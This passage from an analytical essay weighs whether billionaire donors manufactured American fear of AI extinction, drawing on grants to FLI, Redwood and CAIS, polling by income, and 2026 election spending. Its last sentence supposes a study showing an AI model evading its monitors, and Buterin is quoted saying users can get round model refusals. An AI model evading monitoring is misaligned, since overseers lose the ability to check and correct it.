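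Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) projects tens of billions of dollars for the movement's causes. That projection covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, and depends on the listings going ahead. Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety, though some probably would. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that the pledge names no recipients. Smith calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Coefficient already handles more than one family's fortune, and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025.

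Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Redwood Research shows how exposed a group can be to changes in funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's tax filings gave revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept going by spending its savings, and in November 2025 Coefficient gave it $36 million. If a funder that important came to rely on Anthropic's shareholders, Redwood would have a reason to hesitate before publishing something that hurt Anthropic.

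Berger replied that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has "basically no idea" how much it will receive. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had affected Coefficient's grants, but complained that nothing ensures that it couldn't. This objection is weak for the past decade, because most of the money came from Facebook shares, but it is reasonable for the next decade.

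A charity that gets richer as Anthropic grows has a reason to go easy on Anthropic and to avoid backing a halt to AI development, which is the opposite of the bias David Sacks alleges. It has no obvious reason to frighten the public. Suresh Venkatasubramanian suggests one possible reason. He says the message to lawmakers is to be terrified and that "only I can help you". Fear might then bring business or favourable rules to the companies that claim to be careful. But a campaign that persuaded voters to stop AI development would destroy much of those companies' value.

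Moskovitz opposes a pause in AI development. He told Stratechery that only a subgroup of effective altruists wants one, and said, "I'm not on that letter." Some people who fear extinction complain that his grantmaker is reluctant to fund anyone who tries to stop the AI companies. That reluctance could come from a financial interest or from an honest belief that a pause would fail or do harm.

### Buterin's accidental fortune

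A separate charge is that the funders want control, not profit, and the largest single gift in the field is a good test of it. In August 2020 the anonymous founder of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent half of all its coins to Vitalik Buterin, who had not asked for them. The founder wrote that Shiba would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin didn't sell (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*). Buterin's supposed backing also helped market the coin. By the spring of 2021 his coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper.

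Buterin told the rest of the story in a March 2026 post on X, summarised in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026). He expected the price of the coins to collapse and wanted to get rid of them first. To reach them, he had to phone his stepmother in Canada, have her read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, and add it to another number he kept in his backpack. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He then split the remaining coins equally between an Indian Covid relief fund and FLI.

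InfluenceWatch, a conservative guide to advocacy groups, also gives the figure of about $665 million for FLI's half, which is presumably the price of the coins when FLI received them. Buterin thought FLI would get $10 million to $25 million for them. His guess was sensible, because so few people were buying Shiba Inu that a large sale would drive down the price, and it fell by a third after he announced the Covid donation. One cryptocurrency executive told McGregor and colleagues that the real value of that donation was "likely much lower" than the price implied. But FLI got roughly $500 million, at least twenty times what Buterin had expected, and the Covid fund did about as well. The "$1 billion AI policy war chest" in Malwa's headline therefore includes money that went to Covid relief and medical research.

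Before Buterin made the gift, FLI showed him a plan that covered biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, along with projects to promote peace and better public reasoning. He wrote that FLI later went through "an internal pivot" and made cultural and political action its main method. By his account, FLI justified the change by saying that AI was advancing fast and somebody had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies.

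Buterin dislikes much of FLI's work. FLI wants AI models and DNA synthesisers to refuse dangerous requests, and he called such safeguards "very fragile" because users can find ways round them. He fears that once they fail, the next steps will be to ban open-source AI and then to help one "good-guy" company dominate the world. He also expects governments to exempt their national security agencies from any rules, though he thinks those agencies are often a source of the danger. He raised these concerns with FLI several times before going public. But he praised some of its recent work, including a "pro-human" declaration on AI that drew support from conservatives, progressives and libertarians.

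The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not immediately respond to CoinDesk, which published Malwa's article. On its *Finances* page, FLI calls the gift "unconditional" and says that part of it serves as an endowment that helps guarantee the institute's independence. FLI also rules out donations from Big Tech. InfluenceWatch reports that FLI's income in 2023 was $624,714, nearly all of it from one person, and that Buterin's money covered the rest of its costs.

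This is strong evidence against the idea that donors direct the campaign, at least in FLI's case. Its largest donor disagrees with its strategy, has told it so, and can do nothing about it. But FLI is an unusual grantee, because Buterin gave his whole donation at once, without conditions. Redwood and most of Coefficient's other grantees need a renewal every few years, and a funder can influence them just by leaving the renewal uncertain.

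Buterin's loss of control also doesn't answer the objection to one rich man's gift financing a national campaign, and arguably strengthens it. FLI's leaders can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on politics without having to persuade voters, dues-paying members or even Buterin. His gift gave them that power, although he didn't intend it to.

Berger told Smith that philanthropy in general is well suited to "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument behind them but may never win a majority of voters. That is a good reason to fund research that no government or company will pay for. It is less convincing when the money goes into changing the law, because laws are supposed to change by winning a majority.

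### Grantees that criticise their funders' friends

Moskovitz has more control over his money than Buterin does. He told Stratechery that he sometimes disagreed with programme officers at Open Philanthropy but hadn't had time to argue his side, which suggests that staff made many of the decisions. But he said those disagreements, and his sense that AI had become urgent, were probably the main reason he stepped down as Asana's chief executive in 2025, so his control may be growing. He was also unusually direct about using the money to affect policy. He said "we certainly were involved in the chip exports", meaning the limits on sales to China, though he thought most of the group's other policy efforts had "gotten nowhere".

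A donor who controlled his grantees would presumably use them to protect companies he had invested in. Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has cut Anthropic's score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The low scores suggest that Tallinn's investment hasn't made SaferAI much more lenient toward Anthropic, though the first-place ranking could still reflect some favoritism.

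The Center for AI Safety provided a harsher test on 18 November 2026, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main accusation, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The center also objected to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI; Steven Pinker, who in 2023 had criticised spending on AI risk; and some people who want AI to advance faster. By the center's count, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

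Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.2 million in late 2022. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Open Philanthropy's share of the center's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 at nearly half, well below Weiss-Blatt's 90 percent. By either figure, it was a major funder in the year of the extinction statement. Three years later, the center attacked a company that was preparing to go public. Open Philanthropy's co-founder worked there, and Moskovitz's charity had inherited a large stake in it. A funder trying to protect its investment would have wanted the center to keep quiet.

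How much this counts against donor control depends on whether Coefficient still pays a large part of the center's budget, because a group risks more by attacking a funder's friends when it relies on that funder. In either case, the center attacked Anthropic's conduct, and it still agrees with Coefficient that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A funder does not need to tell grantees what to say about that danger if it chooses ones who already believe in it.

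## Did the money create the concern, and do the rich hold it more?

David Sacks argued that donors' money had changed American opinion. His evidence, Roytburg reports, was polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

### The comparison with China

The figures match those in an Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field, published in 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An American could say no out of worry about deepfakes, cheating or losing a job, without having thought about extinction.

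In the same survey, only 40 percent of Canadians and 36 percent of the Dutch saw more benefits than drawbacks. Sacks attributes American doubts to "propaganda money", but he needs another explanation for the Canadians and the Dutch, and it might well cover Americans too. In an earlier round of the Ipsos survey, which the index had also published and which predates ChatGPT, 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans saw more benefits. The gap was therefore about as wide before the open letters of 2023 as after them, and American opinion had become slightly more favourable in between.

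Britons are also doubtful about AI. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in Britain in April 2026 and found that 41 percent were afraid of AI and 24 percent thought it was good for humanity. But Britain is a weak test of Sacks's claim, because effective altruism began at Oxford.

### How many people fear extinction

Survey results on extinction itself vary widely with the question. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate, which add up to the 63 percent in the headlines.

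Two weeks later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. That survey was a few months older, but most of the difference probably comes from the wording, since people can worry about something they think unlikely.

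Even 27 percent of registered voters is tens of millions of people, far too many to be an affluent elite. But most of them don't seem to worry about it much, since only 6 percent of voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their top two issues.

Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about" but cheating, bias and losing their jobs. He was right about 2025. That March, 77 percent of the 1,132 people surveyed for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) were concerned about AI replacing human jobs, and 37 percent were concerned that it would end the human race. Forty-eight percent were *very* concerned about jobs, compared with 14 percent about extinction.

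More people worried about extinction by September 2026 than before, but it was still not the main worry. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

### Rich and poor

Whether fear of AI doom is an elite belief depends more on how it varies by income than on how many people hold it overall. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction and reported the answers by family income.

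| Family income | Named AI as a likely cause | Answered "don't know" | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 15% | 14% | 450 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 16% | 8% | 292 |
| Over $100,000 | 21% | 6% | 242 |

The richest group did name AI more often, which gives the critics some support. But the groups are small, and the margin of error on the six-point gap is, by a rough calculation, about eight points. Richer people also named nuclear war and climate change more often, partly because fewer of them answered "don't know". People in the West, the region that includes Silicon Valley, named AI least often, at 11 percent.

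*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., found that income, social class and education did not predict overall concern in a smaller survey of 403 Americans recruited online in October 2025. Respondents rated their concern about 16 possible harms. Superintelligence, which the study described as an AI that far surpasses humans and might harm humanity, ranked 13th. Spirituality was the only trait with a notable link to that worry, with a correlation of 0.20. The study ignored correlations of 0.15 or less, so it could have missed a slight tendency for richer people to worry more.

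Evidence on education is more indirect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two groups' responses to the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 70 percent agreed with the statement. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. If people picked up this belief at elite universities, one would expect more agreement among the Harvard students. However, the surveys were a year apart and Harvard students are much younger than the average voter, so the gap may have little to do with class.

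On attitudes to AI more generally, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that poorer Americans tended to see AI as a threat and richer ones as a benefit, which runs against the critics' argument. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) found that fear of losing work was spread fairly evenly across education levels. Neither result is about extinction, and *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) notes that earlier surveys of AI attitudes found no consistent pattern by income or education.

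The surveys don't show that fear of extinction is mainly a belief of the affluent, but they are too small to rule out a modest income gap. They also aren't evidence about billionaires, since a family income of $100,000 is far below Jaan Tallinn's.

The only evidence of what the very rich believe is their public statements. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collected these in late 2024 and found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly said AI might cause extinction. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos thought it "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. All three had commercial reasons to play down the danger, so they may worry more than they admit. But if the belief brought status among technology billionaires, more of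 them would presumably have claimed to hold it. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin look like exceptions among the very rich.

### Whether opinion followed the money

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked in April 2023, with a very large sample, and asked again in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs) and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

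| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November to December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | 1,132 |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while the donors were still giving. This should not have happened if the money controlled opinion in any simple way. But concern might have fallen further without the money, and the series has no data from before the publicity because it begins a few weeks after FLI's letter calling for a pause.

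Opinion moved fast again in September 2026. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a thread on X that drew 173 million views. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's importance to the public grew more in a week than it had in the previous year. By comparison, the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million views. Views on X are easy to get and the two counts aren't really comparable, but a resignation that no donor is known to have paid for reached a huge audience, less than two months after the news of the Hugging Face hack.

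The Politico poll began five days after Coxon's thread, so its 63 percent may reflect a peak. By then Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism, and Forlini observes that hostility to AI seems to have grown anyway.

Two experiments suggest that it is hard to deliberately make people more afraid of extinction. Travis M. gave half the participants a one-sentence definition of each harm and the other half a full description with examples. The longer text raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, too little to distinguish from chance. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. Reading a paragraph is very different from years of news coverage, but a donor who only wanted to turn the public against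 AI would have done better to pay for advertisements about children than for warnings about extinction.

The donors may have had a larger effect on journalists and officials, a much smaller group than the public. They paid for research institutes, fellowships and reports that this group draws on when an event like the hack makes AI urgent. A poll would not detect this influence, because it affects which explanations and policies are available before the public is paying attention.

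### Researchers, founders and early dates

Many AI researchers share the concern. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority.

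The survey isn't independent of the donors, because AI Impacts, the research group that runs it, has taken grants from Open Philanthropy. That is a reason to check the wording and whether worried researchers were more likely to reply, but the answers still came from the researchers. A critic could also say that funded courses and papers had persuaded some of them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Perhaps learning about the subject gives people good reasons to worry, or people who already worry learn more about it.

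Alexander mainly argues that leaders of AI companies were discussing the danger before those companies existed, so the companies didn't invent it to promote their products or get favourable rules. Dario Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a debate in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Obsolete points out that he became more cheerful in public as OpenAI grew, the opposite of what one would expect if he had invented the fear to sell products.

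This is convincing evidence that the founders' belief came before their financial interest in it. It is much weaker evidence about philanthropy, because Amodei's 2013 debate was about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that already relied on donations. The early dates also don't refute the critics' claim that money later spread the fear from a few people to millions.

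### Money on both sides in 2026

Advocates of AI safety often say that the industry outspends them. That was true of lobbying, but not of the 2026 midterm elections.

The industry's main political committee was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By October Conway reportedly regretted giving, and Brockman had pulled a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. Hashim and Irwin's account isn't neutral, because they write for Transformer, which belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that has taken money from Open Philanthropy.

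*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million by 6 November, and those on the other side $44.4 million. The larger figure includes populist groups such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which draw on teachers' unions, Democratic donors and technology workers. These groups object to who controls AI and say little about extinction. But by mid-October Tomorrow Together had announced only $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against Leading the Future's candidates. Unless the populist groups spent heavily in the last three weeks, the safety groups alone outspent the industry's super PACs.

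Much of the safety money came from a new source, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the Public First network (separate from the polling firm). Critics who have spent years following Moskovitz's grants could now make a simpler complaint, that an AI company is paying to elect the people who will regulate it.

Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Hashim concluded before the vote that "no amount of PAC money" could overcome the public's wish for regulation. The results fit his view, but the national swing to the Democrats could explain them equally well. Public First's network backed candidates in both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. If the network's money or message had decided those races, the candidates' party should have mattered less. All 11 of the populists' targets lost, but most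 of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

Local votes on data centres are clearer evidence that voters oppose parts of the industry, because the ballot questions had no party labels. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures, but concerns about electricity prices, water and noise could explain these results without any fear of extinction.

Both sides would find it awkward to apply their own argument consistently. Safety advocates probably couldn't have made voters dislike AI by spending millions if the industry couldn't make them like it by doing the same. If Sacks is right that money manufactures opinion, he should be equally suspicious of the opinions on his own side.

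In the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston describes using AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and sorting them into nine lines of attack. Each line surged right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry groups, including Leading the Future. Johnston concludes that the charge of running a funded campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

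Johnston runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors and criticises AI companies, so he isn't neutral either. He also found heavy posting from people with no known ties to the industry. A sudden burst of similar posts is weak evidence of coordination, because thousands of people were reacting to the same news. Wang's case against the effective altruists has the same weakness.

### What a list of donors can prove

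A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the funding record has so little to say about who holds a belief. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that fear of AI doom is an elite belief and that it is widespread. They then learn that billionaires fund the advocacy. If the belief is an elite one, such funding is very likely, say 90 percent. But billionaires also pay for campaigns on causes that ordinary people care about, such as cancer and education, so suppose it is 80 percent likely if the belief is widespread. The new probability that it is an elite belief is

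0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

The discovery has moved them from 50 percent to 53. The shift depends on the ratio of 90 to 80, which is too close to one to change anybody's mind much, however large the grants are.

Suppose a good survey finds no difference in concern between rich and poor, and that this result is 20 percent likely if the belief is an elite one and 60 percent likely if it is widespread. The same calculation lowers the probability that it is an elite belief from 53 percent to 27 percent. The survey changes the probability far more than the whole list of donors did, because it directly measures whether the rich are more concerned.

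The real surveys are not that good. If small samples made the result 35 percent likely in the first case and 50 percent in the second, the probability would fall only to 44 percent. Surveys also show only who holds a belief now. If rich people had held it first and then successfully paid to spread it, the income gap would have closed, and today's poll would look the same as if the gap had never existed.

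Funding is even weaker evidence about whether the danger is real. Moskovitz would presumably have given the money whether good or bad arguments had persuaded him, so his grants are not much evidence for the danger. To use them as evidence against it, a critic would have to show that billionaires are more likely to fund warnings when the warnings are false. As Adelstein says, some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

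Money does matter when people ask to be believed on their word. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an independent expert would warn of disaster 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. Her warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so it is good evidence. If her salary depended on warning, she might warn 80 percent of the time even when there was no danger, and her warning would then be almost no evidence at all. The researcher who said her superiors at Johns Hopkins pushed staff to present problems as catastrophic was describing this situation. Huang's claim that there is nothing to fear from the chips he sells is weaker evidence for the same reason.

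Agreement among ten grantees of one funder may deserve less weight than agreement among ten strangers, especially if the funder chose the grantees because they agreed. But testimony that costs the speaker money deserves more weight. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal makes it hard to believe that he was warning about AI for the money, though it doesn't make him right.

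None of these reasons for discounting a claim applies to an argument or experiment that other people can check. If Redwood Research shows that a model evades its monitors, a critic of Moskovitz can run the same test.
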